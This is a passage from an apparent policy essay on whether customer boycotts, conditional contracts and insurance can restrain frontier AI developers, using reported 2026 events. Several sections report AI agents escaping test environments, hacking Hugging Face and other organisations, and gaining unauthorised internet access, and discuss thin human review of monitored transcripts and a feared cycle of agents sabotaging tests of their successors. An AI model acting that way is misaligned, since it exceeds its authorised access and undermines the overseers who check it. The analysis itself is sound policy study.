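But Anthropic also survived losing its biggest government customer, and its revenue went on to grow enormously. It could afford to refuse the Pentagon partly because businesses were paying it so much more. If the customers who worry most about military AI boycotted a developer and badly reduced that income, they might leave it more dependent on the state and less able to resist military demands. This is a guess about how managers would behave.

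Supporters of demand restraint can reply that danger doesn't depend on how much is spent. A $200 million contract for targeting or surveillance could put far more people at risk than billions of dollars spent on help with spreadsheets. They can add that military purchases are also demand, and that someone in government decides to make them. This is a good reply, but it changes who has to show restraint. Subscribers can't cancel the Pentagon's contract, but officials, legislators who control budgets, courts, voters, and the developers' own staff and managers can affect it.

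### Whether China would continue anyway

The objection that Marcus tried to answer, that Chinese developers will carry on whatever Americans do, involves both rivalry between companies and demand from states. It is a prediction about what China would do in a situation that hasn't arisen, though people often treat it as obvious.

The Chinese government wants people to use AI. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan called "AI Plus", with targets of more than 70% penetration for AI agents and new smart devices by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. American subscribers have no influence over that plan. Chinese developers are also competitive. Moonshot sells its Kimi K3.1 Pro at half the price of Claude Opus 5.5, and Yeni Şafak cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that open models, many of which are Chinese, trail closed ones by about four months. If American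 companies withdrew a product, foreign customers could switch to a Chinese one.

However, these are targets for use. China could reach 90% by getting factories, clinics and phone makers to adopt today's models, without training anything more dangerous. The targets also suggest that the government doesn't expect adoption to happen quickly enough by itself. If anything, that supports the idea that demand matters, though the state there is trying to raise it.

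The four-month gap is ambiguous too. Chinese laboratories might reach the frontier on their own soon after the Americans stopped, or they may be staying close by learning from American models, in which case an American slowdown would slow them too. Both could be partly true, and the size of the gap alone isn't enough to tell how much each contributes.

There is also little evidence that China would reject a joint slowdown. In a section on why the race can't slow down, the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* describes Anthropic's proposal for a coordinated pause as an extremely complex process of AI arms control. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* notes that the huge infrastructure behind frontier models would complicate any attempt to monitor or enforce a slowdown.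 These are serious obstacles, but they concern how to check an agreement and would affect Washington as much as Beijing. An institute at Fudan University in Shanghai has published an account of the proposal that stresses its strict limitations. This shows that Chinese academics are following the debate, but it is almost no evidence of what their government would agree to.

China would very probably go on spreading AI at home whatever Americans bought. It is much less clear that Chinese companies would build the most dangerous new models on the same schedule if American companies slowed down. How much this matters depends on the reason for refusing AI. A hospital in Ohio that turns down an unreliable diagnostic tool protects its patients whatever hospitals in Chengdu do. But what happens in China matters a great deal to someone who boycotts OpenAI to delay superintelligence.

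### What made developers slow down in 2026

Developers slowed down several times in 2026, and these decisions are a test of who controls the pace. If customers control it, at least some of the slowdowns should have followed a loss of sales.

After July's attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters for any work that could execute code or use tools with internet access. On 18 August it announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, on the latest models it meant to deploy. That pause lasted two weeks, but OpenAI's largest planned training run of this kind stayed on hold for longer. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) gives two causes, the attack and early evidence that the coming Astra model might reach the "Critical"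 level of hacking ability under OpenAI's safety rules.

OpenAI said that meeting the new security standards had caused significant costs and delays to its frontier research. Its expanded monitoring, in which automated systems look for signs of trouble as a model works, added an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covered. A company that cared only about beating its rivals would have tried hard to avoid these costs and delays.

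At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. A month later it said it had halted external tests of hacking ability and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks.

OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. This time it had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems. They succeeded in some cases, and found previously unknown flaws in software that OpenAI and many others use. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that one flaw was in Brotli, a common data compression tool, and could have let attackers run their own code on affected systems. OpenAI fixed the problems and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause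 began, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. It now bars internet access during frontier training.

OpenAI gave up its plan to release a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to the public in October, Reuters reported on 28 September, citing the Wall Street Journal. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

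In each case the apparent trigger was something a model had done or might be able to do, and none seems to have followed a fall in demand. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in the quarter when it paused its environments, and thezvi thinks that OpenAI did better than Anthropic in those months. The closest thing to a loss of demand was Anthropic's slower growth, and its most visible commercial response was to cut the price of Opus. OpenAI's earlier price cut had probably put some pressure on Anthropic to do this. Even so, a lower price encourages the AI use that a boycott is meant to reduce.

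That is fairly good evidence that developers can slow down without any push from falling sales. But it hardly shows that falling sales wouldn't slow them, because no frontier developer's sales fell sharply in 2026. Customers may also have been part of OpenAI's motive. Businesses are unlikely to give an AI agent access to their systems if they think it might attack someone else's, and OpenAI has had to inform more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Its managers may well have worried about losing customers before any left. OpenAI's own explanation, quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*, was that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. Outsiders can't easily tell how much each concern mattered.

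The pauses also count against the strongest version of the rivalry argument, that fear of rivals prevents every unilateral pause. OpenAI slowed down in August without waiting for its competitors, while Meta, as PYMNTS's headline suggests, was speeding up. Fear of rivals may still limit how long a pause lasts. OpenAI lost little of its position in pauses of two weeks and 11 days, and nobody has yet seen a leading developer stop alone for six months. Kaplan's claim that a lone pause would merely change who leads is about a stop of that length, so the events of 2026 don't settle it.

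At Anthropic, such a decision would rest with a few people. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by its seven co-founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, although an independent trust will generally be able to choose a majority of the board. Ordinary shareholders who disliked losing sales would find it hard to overrule the founders. This makes it easier for the founders to turn down money on principle, as they did with the Pentagon, but also to endure a boycott if they think the boycotters are wrong.

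## The case for conditional buying

Even founders who could endure a boycott would find it harder to ignore a large customer that offered to keep paying in return for one specific change. Supporters of conditional buying agree with boycotters that customers have influence, but think that leaving uses it up. A customer that stays can ask for something each year when its contract comes up for renewal, but once it has left, it can only offer to come back.

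Rune Kvist, a former Anthropic employee, co-founded the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup based on a version of this idea. He told Fortune (2025) that regulation is "hard to get right" and that AI companies were already walking back their voluntary safety commitments. He wants the market to reward careful suppliers instead.

Conditional buying works only if the buyer states a requirement, the supplier proves that it complies, and the buyer checks the proof and takes its business elsewhere if the supplier fails. A supplier can promise anything if nobody will check, and it can ignore a bad result if the buyer will renew the contract anyway.

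### Stating a requirement

Public bodies in the European Union can base their contracts on the European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025). "High-risk" is the EU's legal term for AI in sensitive uses, such as deciding who gets welfare benefits. Under these clauses, before delivery, the supplier must identify the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. It must test the system against measures fixed in advance and give the buyer the documentation. The buyer's staff must be able to override the system's output and halt the system, for example with a stop button.

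The clauses are voluntary (Inside Privacy, 2025), and they leave the hardest decisions open. The annex on accuracy is blank except for an instruction to describe the required levels. Another clause lets the supplier judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Sanchez-Graells, in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, objects that the clauses by design put no substantive constraints on how anyone develops or uses AI. A town council buying software to screen benefit claims would have to decide for itself how many wrongful refusals to tolerate. If it has nobody qualified to do that, it will probably accept whatever figure the supplier suggests.

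The United States already has a clause in force. The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for federal agencies, applied it to new solicitations from 19 October 2026. It covers contracts in which an agency buys a large language model, or a product built around one, and puts government data into it. Much of the clause protects that data, but some terms concern the model's behaviour. According to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*, the supplier must provide commercially reasonable means for officials to oversee the model and intervene, and must report a material violation within 72 hours of learning of it. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* adds that the supplier has seven days to tell the government about any material change that weakens the model's safety guardrails. This term is valuable because developers update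 their models so often that test results may be out of date within two months.

The American clause also overrides the supplier's commercial terms, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026). Few private customers could insist on that.

### Proof that a buyer can check

The main weakness of conditional buying is that customers can't easily tell how safe a model is. The worst failures may be too rare to show up in thousands of tests. The supplier also knows far more than the buyer and often runs the tests itself, as Epic did with the sepsis tool that disappointed hospitals. If buyers can't tell a careful developer from a careless one, the careful one pays for extra testing without gaining sales.

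The EU template deals with this through audits. Once a year, or after any substantial modification, the public buyer can inspect the supplier's premises, interview its staff and examine how it manages risk. If the auditor finds defects, the supplier must fix them by a deadline or be in default. The buyer may publish the conclusions, which could help other buyers who can't afford their own audit. The buyer normally pays for the auditor and compensates the supplier with a reasonable fee, but it owes the supplier nothing if the audit uncovers a breach. A ministry could manage these costs, but they might keep a small town from ever using its right to an audit.

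The American government can run its own automated tests of a model for safety, bias and truthfulness, and can suspend use at any time. But there are limits on what it can see. A June draft, described in Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), exempted suppliers from disclosing source code, trade secrets or the model's weights (its trained parameters). The final clause requires a system that works in several steps to supply a summary of the steps it records, but not an explanation of its internal reasoning.

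A contractor may not know much more about an AI model than the government does, because many contractors build their products around another company's model. Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) warns that such a contractor is responsible for the model without controlling it, and may depend on the developer to learn about changes and security incidents.

Even a perfect inspection would cover only what the buyer receives. An audit of the version of ChatGPT an agency bought would have missed the experimental models behind July's attack on Hugging Face. To address that kind of danger, a buyer would need a contract term covering the developer's conduct in its own laboratory. Neither the American clause nor the European template contains one.

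### Insurers as inspectors

Insurers could do the checking for buyers who lack the expertise, and have good reason to do it properly, since they pay if they get it wrong. Kvist's company has written a standard for AI agents called AIUC-1. According to Zeltser, it has more than 50 controls, with an annual audit and technical retests every quarter. Accredited outside firms do the auditing. Companies whose agents pass could get better insurance terms. Kvist compares certification to airbags and anti-lock brakes, which earn drivers cheaper car insurance.

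Insurers already do something like this on a small scale. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that before selling a policy for AI risks, insurers often use simulations to estimate how likely a system is to make errors, which amounts to auditing the technology. Brokers and insurers told the newspaper that they could also require developers and the firms that use their models to have guardrails as a condition of cover.

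So far there isn't nearly enough insurance for this to discipline a frontier developer. Munich Re, one of the few insurers to offer cover for errors by AI models, limits it to $50 million. The largest AI companies would buy billions of dollars' worth, but the head of one specialist insurer said that such cover "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". The small limits also weaken insurers' incentive to inspect. An insurer with a $50 million limit loses the same amount whether an accident does $60 million of damage or $60 billion, so it has little financial reason to worry about the difference, which matters most to people who fear catastrophes.

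Many insurers are moving towards excluding AI from ordinary policies, which spares them from having to judge it. One exclusion, quoted in National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers*, applies to any claim arising from the "use, deployment, or development" of AI by anyone. According to aicentral's *The coverage gap*, insurers are doing this because thousands of firms rely on the same few models, and they fear that one fault could make all those firms claim at once, whereas they could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at a single company.

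An insurance exclusion for AI might make a cautious firm use less of it, but developers can't tell from the exclusion what to improve. Competition between insurers also weakens exclusions. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, has said it will advise clients to look elsewhere if their insurer excludes AI.

Good insurance might even increase the use of AI. Fortune describes AIUC's certificate as a reason for companies to adopt agents sooner. Whether that is welcome may depend on whether the goal is safer agents or fewer of them.

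### Why a few large customers matter

Conditions carry more weight when losing the customer would hurt the supplier. Anthropic's revenue was about $33 billion in the nine months to September 2026. Five customers, none accounting for more than 10%, brought in about a quarter of that, an average of about $1.7 billion each. Matching one of them over the same period would take roughly nine million people paying $20 a month. Below the top five, about 250 customers had each brought in at least $10 million over the previous year, as Financial Express reports. Five companies, or even 250, could agree on a safety requirement far more easily than nine million subscribers.

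Anthropic hasn't named the five, and even customers that large may not be free to leave. A company that has built its own product on Claude might have the most influence over Anthropic and also the most to lose from a dispute. ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026) cites a poll of 500 American executives in which 47% said their business would stop functioning properly if its main AI supplier shut off service tomorrow. A supplier that knows a customer is this dependent can probably disregard its threats to leave.

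Last summer the government ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its top models, and the company could comply in time only by switching them off for everyone. One technology executive told ITPro that teams which already assumed any model could become unavailable overnight barely noticed. A buyer who wants to set conditions should first have a second supplier ready, as those teams did.

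Amazon and Google may be poorly placed to set terms for Anthropic, even though its customers made 47% of their purchases through the two companies' cloud services in 2025. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) notes that they are also Anthropic's investors, suppliers and rivals. As investors, they gain when it sells more, and a rival's demand for safeguards could easily be an attempt to slow a competitor down.

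### The example of cage-free eggs

Supporters of corporate pressure often point to the campaigns for cage-free eggs. Animal-welfare groups pressed restaurant chains, grocers and food manufacturers to stop buying eggs from caged hens, without requiring anyone to give up eggs altogether. They typically campaigned against one company until it pledged to change by a certain date, and then moved on to another.

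The Open Wing Alliance, a coalition of these groups, has counted more than 2,000 such pledges worldwide and reported that companies had met roughly nine in ten of those already due. That rate is high, but the count comes from the campaigners and relies heavily on companies' own reports. Some large American grocers, including Walmart and Kroger, also backed away from their targets for 2025. Still, the share of American hens living cage-free rose from about 10% in 2016 to about 40% in 2024. State laws, such as California's ban on selling eggs from caged hens, account for part of the increase.

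Cage-free egg pledges were unusually easy to check. An inspector could see whether a barn had cages without the farmer's help, and certification schemes already existed. A company could count what share of its eggs qualified. Each pledge also had a date, so campaigners could publish the names of companies that missed it and resume campaigning against them.

There is no such test for "safe AI", but buyers can check some of what a developer does nearly as easily as they can check for a cage. They can find out whether outside evaluators examined a model before its release, whether the developer published the evaluators' findings, and whether it reported an incident on time. These conditions are much easier to enforce than a promise that the model is safe, but they are less valuable because a model can go through all of these procedures and still be dangerous.

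The comparison also fails on cost and choice of supplier. Cage-free eggs cost somewhat more to produce, and the buyer could pay the difference. A developer that held back a frontier model for six months might fall behind its competitors, a loss that most customers could not make up. A grocer could find another egg farm, while a firm that wants the most capable model has only a few suppliers to choose from.

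### Paying for the frontier all the same

A bank might move its business from OpenAI to Anthropic because it thinks Anthropic is more careful, as some ChatGPT users did after the Pentagon dispute. The bank would still be paying a company that trains frontier models and that spent the equivalent of 55% of its revenue on computing in the first half of 2026. The bank may also soon be paying a lot more. According to the Indian Express article *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026), a typical group of customers who spent $100 on Claude a year ago now spends about $900.

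Supporters can reply that the bank was going to buy a frontier model from someone, so its choice should be compared with OpenAI keeping the contract. If caution wins business, other developers have a reason to copy it. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that it delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns. A company can more easily accept such delays if its customers approve of them, though there is no sign that customers asked for this one.

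The reply is much stronger when the bank sets a condition that any supplier could meet. If the bank just prefers Anthropic, OpenAI learns that it lost a customer but not what to change. If the bank says it will buy from whichever developer lets outsiders test its models before release, OpenAI can win the contract back by allowing those tests. Neither approach will satisfy someone like Barnett, who thinks the training itself is the danger.

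### Buyers who want fewer safeguards

The conditions a buyer sets may not favour safety. The first draft of GSA's clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have licensed the government to use a supplier's AI for "any lawful Government purpose". Under the draft, the system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the supplier's discretionary policies. A developer with a policy against its model helping with mass surveillance might have had to allow that use wherever it was legal. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) connects the draft to the Pentagon's demand that Anthropic accept "all lawful purposes".

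After heavy criticism from industry, GSA withdrew the draft's broad licence in June and limited the government to the purposes in each contract and the features the supplier sells commercially. This shows that suppliers can resist a bad condition when enough of them object. It is weaker evidence that they will defend safeguards, because they were also complaining about other things, such as a ban on foreign components. The final clause also still overrides a supplier's commercial terms, which could matter if the supplier relies on those terms to forbid certain uses.

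Supporters also reply that the government will set its terms whatever anyone else does, so if careful buyers stay out of the market, developers will hear only from customers who want fewer limits. This is a fair point against a boycott, but it assumes that one customer's conditions can offset another's. Often they can't, because a developer can sell a hospital a version of its model with strict guardrails and sell an army a version with few. The hospital's conditions then make its patients safer but do nothing for the people the army is watching. To help them, a buyer would have to set a condition on everything the developer sells, such as a refusal to supply mass surveillance to anyone. A single hospital could not get that, but one of Anthropic's five largest customers might.

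## Which AI dangers depend on a willing customer

Buyers who refuse AI or set conditions on it can protect people only from dangers that depend in some way on buyers. Narayanan and Kapoor may well be right that most harm comes from deployment, but whoever decides to deploy AI isn't always a customer. It may be the user who gets hurt, a tax office, a criminal, or the company that built the model. Whether a boycott would help depends on which of them has to choose AI before harm can occur.

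### Harm to the person who chooses

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to chatbots playing invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October, claiming that its design had made him emotionally dependent on one of the chatbots. In November 2025 Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters. The company agreed to settle the case in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot caused his death.

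Abstaining works better against this kind of harm than against any other. Someone who never opens a companion chatbot can't come to depend on it, however many other people do. Over a third of UK citizens have used AI for emotional support or social interaction, according to the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the British government's AI Security Institute. Most of them presumably came to no harm, and some may have felt less lonely. But abstaining may be hard for someone who already depends on a chatbot, and a 14-year-old may need a parent to make that decision.

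### Harm to people whom an institution assesses

Dutch parents who applied for childcare benefits in the 2010s had no say in how the tax authority checked them. It gave each new application a risk score using a model trained on past applications, and one of the factors was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Officials investigated the applicants with high scores. The authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, and many could not repay the money it demanded. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. That December, the national data protection regulator fined the tax authority €2.75 million, partly for how it had used nationality.

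A parent could have avoided the model only by giving up the benefit. The tax authority could have protected every applicant from it by turning it down, so restraint by one institution can achieve far more than restraint by one person. (Employers who require their staff to use AI leave them with a similarly poor choice.)

Rejecting the model would not have prevented the whole scandal, though. The rules made families repay large sums over small errors, and officials also used nationality to look for fraud without the model. An institution that refuses AI does what it would have done otherwise, which may be just as unfair. Hospitals had a better alternative to Epic's sepsis tool, because their doctors were already diagnosing the disease.

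### Misuse by a few people

In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The criminal then threatened to publish the data unless the organisations paid, sometimes demanding more than $500,000.

If nine in ten of Claude's users had cancelled the month before, this criminal would still have had access. The damage depends on how much a model can help an attacker and how many attackers can use it, and neither changes much when law-abiding people stop paying. A boycott would help only if it delayed more capable models or pushed developers to watch their users more closely. Anthropic caught this criminal and was able to close the accounts because Claude runs on computers that Anthropic or its partners control.

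### Open-weight models already released

Once someone has downloaded an open-weight model, its developer cannot cut off their access. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) identified almost 35,000 downloadable files that adapt image generators to depict a particular person. Nearly all the people depicted were women. Users had downloaded the files almost 15 million times. Most of the files build on open models such as Stable Diffusion, and making a new file takes about 20 photographs and a home computer.

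The person who makes such a picture may have paid nothing, and the model's developer may not know about it. Civitai, which hosted most of these files, banned models of real people in May 2025 under pressure from payment companies. The ban probably made these models harder to find, but it could not remove the copies people already had.

If every customer of every AI developer stopped paying tomorrow, people could still run today's open-weight models. A boycott could at most discourage the release of stronger ones. Even that is uncertain, because a company that gives a model away has less to lose from a boycott than one that sells it. It might care more about its reputation, or whatever it hoped to gain from the release, than about lost sales.

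### Incidents inside the developers

No outside customer had to choose the AI system that did most of the damage in July's attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the incident occurred during internal tests of hacking ability, and attributes it mainly to a research model used only within the company. *OpenAI Reveals How AI Agents Breached Hugging Face* (Underhill, 2026) reports that OpenAI never intended to release this model, which was about the same size as the commercial model GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure as well as Hugging Face's systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that they got into other companies' systems and that OpenAI had failed to act on several earlier signs of trouble.

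The models were running with reduced safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the guardrails in the company's products would have detected the behaviour as unsafe. OpenAI's customers therefore had stronger safeguards than its own researchers did.

The same was true of the tests in which Claude models broke into three organisations, which Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed on 30 July. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) identifies the models as Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and a research model that Anthropic did not intend for general release. All ran without the cyber safeguards in Anthropic's released products, because the company was doing pre-release tests of what they could do. A later search found a fourth incident, and all four happened in tests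 built by the same outside partner, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) traces several reported incidents to internal deployment. It cites a Reuters story of 18 September, based on Wall Street Journal reporting, that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies, and a BBC report that Meta had said its AI hacked another company. It also cites press reports that OpenAI's agents had meddled with US government websites and infiltrated an Australian one.

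In the incident that preceded OpenAI's September pause, an agent got out of its restricted environment during a training run and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but stopping the run took another two and a half hours.

The known consequences were mostly intrusions into computer systems. These are far less severe than the catastrophes Barnett fears, but they show that a model can harm outsiders before anyone buys it. Much of the evidence comes from the companies themselves. OpenAI invited two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the Hugging Face attack, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July, which excluded the early warning signs.

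A boycott could prevent a similar incident only indirectly, by leading a developer to train fewer powerful models or to take more care with them.

### AI that does the research

Apollo Research, which studies deceptive and otherwise dangerous behaviour in AI, had warned about internal deployment more than a year earlier. Its report *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) argued that the companies building the most advanced future systems would use them internally first. Apollo's announcement of the report, published under the same title (2025), called the governance of these systems a "critical blind spot". The events of 2026 bear out much of that warning.

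Developers now rely on AI for a large part of their research. Pistillo and colleagues collect these figures from the companies' own publications:

- About 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time in August 2026.
- Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development that month, up from less than 1% in February. To "lead" here means to do most of a task from a general request while people supervise and approve the result.
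- Claude wrote more than 90% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, as of November.
- OpenAI's research organisation used 5.7 workdays of agent effort for each workday of human labour, also as of November.

These figures measure activity, which is a poor guide to how much faster the research goes. Anthropic said in August that AI had made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates that coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's effective output. He bases this on Anthropic's report that its contributors added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. He assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, and some of his colleagues disagree with him. Anthropic's and Kwa's claims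 could both be true, since a researcher who writes code twice as fast may still have to wait for chips to run the experiment.

Outsiders have had trouble checking any of this. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its February case about the risks of automated research, partly because of the size and wording of a staff survey. METR produced a more extensive assessment in November, but Pistillo and colleagues say most of its decisive evidence was redacted.

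People still set the overall direction and make the most consequential decisions, but they check very little of the work. On Anthropic's most-used internal platform, automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, or one or two in every thousand. People review about 50 of the flagged transcripts, or roughly one in every one to two million of all transcripts.

Companies also have a growing incentive to automate the remaining human work. Suppose AI does 90% of a project almost instantly and people do the rest at their old speed, so the project takes a tenth of its original time. Automating another 5% of the original work would then halve that time. Pistillo and colleagues use this principle, Amdahl's law, to explain why the time spent on human review will seem harder and harder to justify. Anthropic has already reported that Claude sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for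 people.

They most fear what they call a misalignment cycle. An AI agent with the wrong goals could influence how its successor is trained, or sabotage the tests that should reveal the problem, so that each new model inherits the fault and is better at acting on it. This cycle does not depend on anyone buying the AI. It is still a prediction, and Anthropic says Claude does not yet work fully autonomously on any part of the company's research that it has measured.

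Buyers can't easily refuse to support something they don't know about. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) finds that legal duties mostly begin when a company releases a system to outsiders. It also notes that companies often fix their products because of public scrutiny, which internal systems don't get. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) calls for developers to report specific information about these systems. A large customer could require the same information in its contract, which would probably do more to reduce the danger from internal systems than quietly cancelling.

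### When adoption itself is the danger

It is harder to say whether customers could prevent the danger that Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe. They think humanity could permanently lose control of its future without any AI plotting against it or suddenly becoming much more capable. Their argument goes like this:

1. Economies, cultures and governments broadly serve people's interests, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
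2. People keep them that way partly through deliberate choices, such as voting and boycotts, and partly because these systems need them. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers.
3. As AI takes over work and decisions, these systems need people less, and both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Some of these systems already reward things that are bad for people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
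5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others. Companies that profit from AI can lobby for laws that favour it, for example. If the government steps in by handing out AI's profits, people come to depend on the government, which no longer depends on them.
6. If all these systems drift away from human interests together, people could lose the ability to influence them, and perhaps even to meet their basic needs.

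In this account, the harm comes from adopting AI, so refusing to use it looks like the obvious remedy. A law firm that keeps its junior lawyers instead of replacing them with AI preserves a little of the economy's need for people, regardless of what OpenAI is training.

But Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that insist on close human oversight to fall behind competitors that let AI decide. If the law firm's rivals use AI to charge half as much, it may lose its clients, and its junior lawyers would then lose their jobs anyway. Firms also have less reason to train people for work they expect AI to take over, which makes the switch more likely. Countries face the same problem. If only some give up the economic benefits of AI, the most powerful economies could end up being those where people have the least influence.

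For this reason Kulveit and colleagues think attempts to limit AI's influence will mostly be "stopgaps". They still think cultural norms against overly autonomous AI are worth trying, along with regulation and taxes, but expect all of these to need international coordination. They also warn that the more valuable the uses people give up, the stronger the incentive to get round the limits.

Their argument also suggests that consumers should act early if they act at all. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, and most consumers have money to spend because they work. If AI took over most jobs, companies could ignore a boycott by people with little money left to spend.

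Competition is stronger in some fields than in others. A court that keeps human judges doesn't lose its cases to a faster court, and a village school can keep employing teachers as long as the public pays for them. Refusal to use AI could last much longer in places like these than in software or finance. In more competitive fields, it would need a rule that covers competitors too. *Position* (2026) argues for one such rule, a "token tax" on AI. Within a country, the tax would make AI more expensive for every firm, so a firm that used less of it would be at less of a disadvantage. It would not affect competitors abroad unless their governments adopted it too.

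The argument has weak points. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government funded by AI to one funded by oil, which can neglect its citizens because it doesn't need their taxes. But Norway earns a great deal from oil and is still a democracy, though it was one before it found the oil. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that these scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while people were still better than AI at many jobs, firms would have less reason to replace them, and step 3 might never get very far.

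Ending competition might not be enough either. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that a single AI system trying to promote human welfare could leave people with authority in name only. The problem would be how the system weighs its goals, and buyers could do little about it except decline to give such a system control.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) offers some evidence of how the process might begin. It studies real conversations in which people risk losing control of their own beliefs, values or actions to a chatbot. It suggests that teams of people and AI could produce work that reflects human values less well but still outcompete people working alone because they are more efficient. A harm that people can avoid by not using AI could then contribute to a wider change that none of them can stop alone. This link is plausible, but nobody has observed it across an economy.

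The table shows where restraint reduces people's exposure by itself, and where it can help only by slowing the development of new models.

| Danger | Does restraint reduce exposure directly? | Does it work only by slowing development? | How strong is the evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to the person who chooses AI | Yes, for anyone who abstains | No | Strong that abstaining prevents exposure; weaker on how often chatbots cause serious harm |
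| Harm to people whom an institution assesses | Yes, if the institution refuses | No | Strong in the Dutch case, though the alternative to AI may be no fairer |
| Misuse by a few people | Hardly at all | Mostly, unless it also leads developers to screen users better | Strong that one user can do serious harm; weak on whether a boycott would delay better tools |
| Open-weight models already released | No | Yes, and only for future models | Strong that people can keep using the copies they have |
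| Training, testing and internal deployment | No | Mostly, unless it also makes developers more careful | Strong for the 2026 break-ins, though largely from the companies themselves; speculative for a misalignment cycle |
| Gradual disempowerment | Yes, if enough competitors refuse together | No, though slower development would allow more time | Mostly theoretical |

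## How far customers' money and data feed frontier development

A boycott reduces the dangers that arise inside a developer only if it takes away something the developer needs to build new models. Customers supply money and data. Outsiders once had to guess how much the money mattered, but Anthropic had to publish its accounts in October before it could sell shares to the public, so anyone can now see how it spends what customers pay.

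### Where a customer's payment goes

Anthropic took in $16.286 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026). Running Claude for paying customers cost about $2.4 billion, or 15 cents of each dollar they paid. Marketing and fees to partners, such as the cloud companies that resell Claude, cost roughly another 19 cents. That left about 66 cents for research, salaries and everything else, according to calculations in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

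Anthropic used most of its compute for its own work. Tom's Hardware calculates that at least $5.9 billion went to training, research and internal use, after subtracting from the total compute bill the cost of serving paying customers and an upper estimate of $640 million for free users. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) gives $9.7 billion for research computing and infrastructure. That is more than Anthropic's entire compute bill, so it must include other spending, and may be the whole research budget, including salaries. The $5.9 billion is consistent with the filed total, though it may include some internal use that has little to do with building models.

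Anthropic's net loss of $80.7 billion for the six months is a poor guide to its finances. Hindustan Times reports that $72.4 billion of it came from a rise in the value of notes that investors could exchange for shares. The notes gained value as the company did, and accounting rules treat that gain as a loss for the company. The operating loss, the amount by which the cost of running the business exceeded revenue, was only $693 million.

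### If Anthropic lost a tenth of its revenue

Suppose a boycott had cut Anthropic's revenue by 10% in those six months. The company would have lost about $1.63 billion in sales and saved at most $0.24 billion in serving costs, which leaves a gap of about $1.39 billion. (The gap would have been closer to $1.1 billion if marketing costs and partners' fees had fallen in proportion.)

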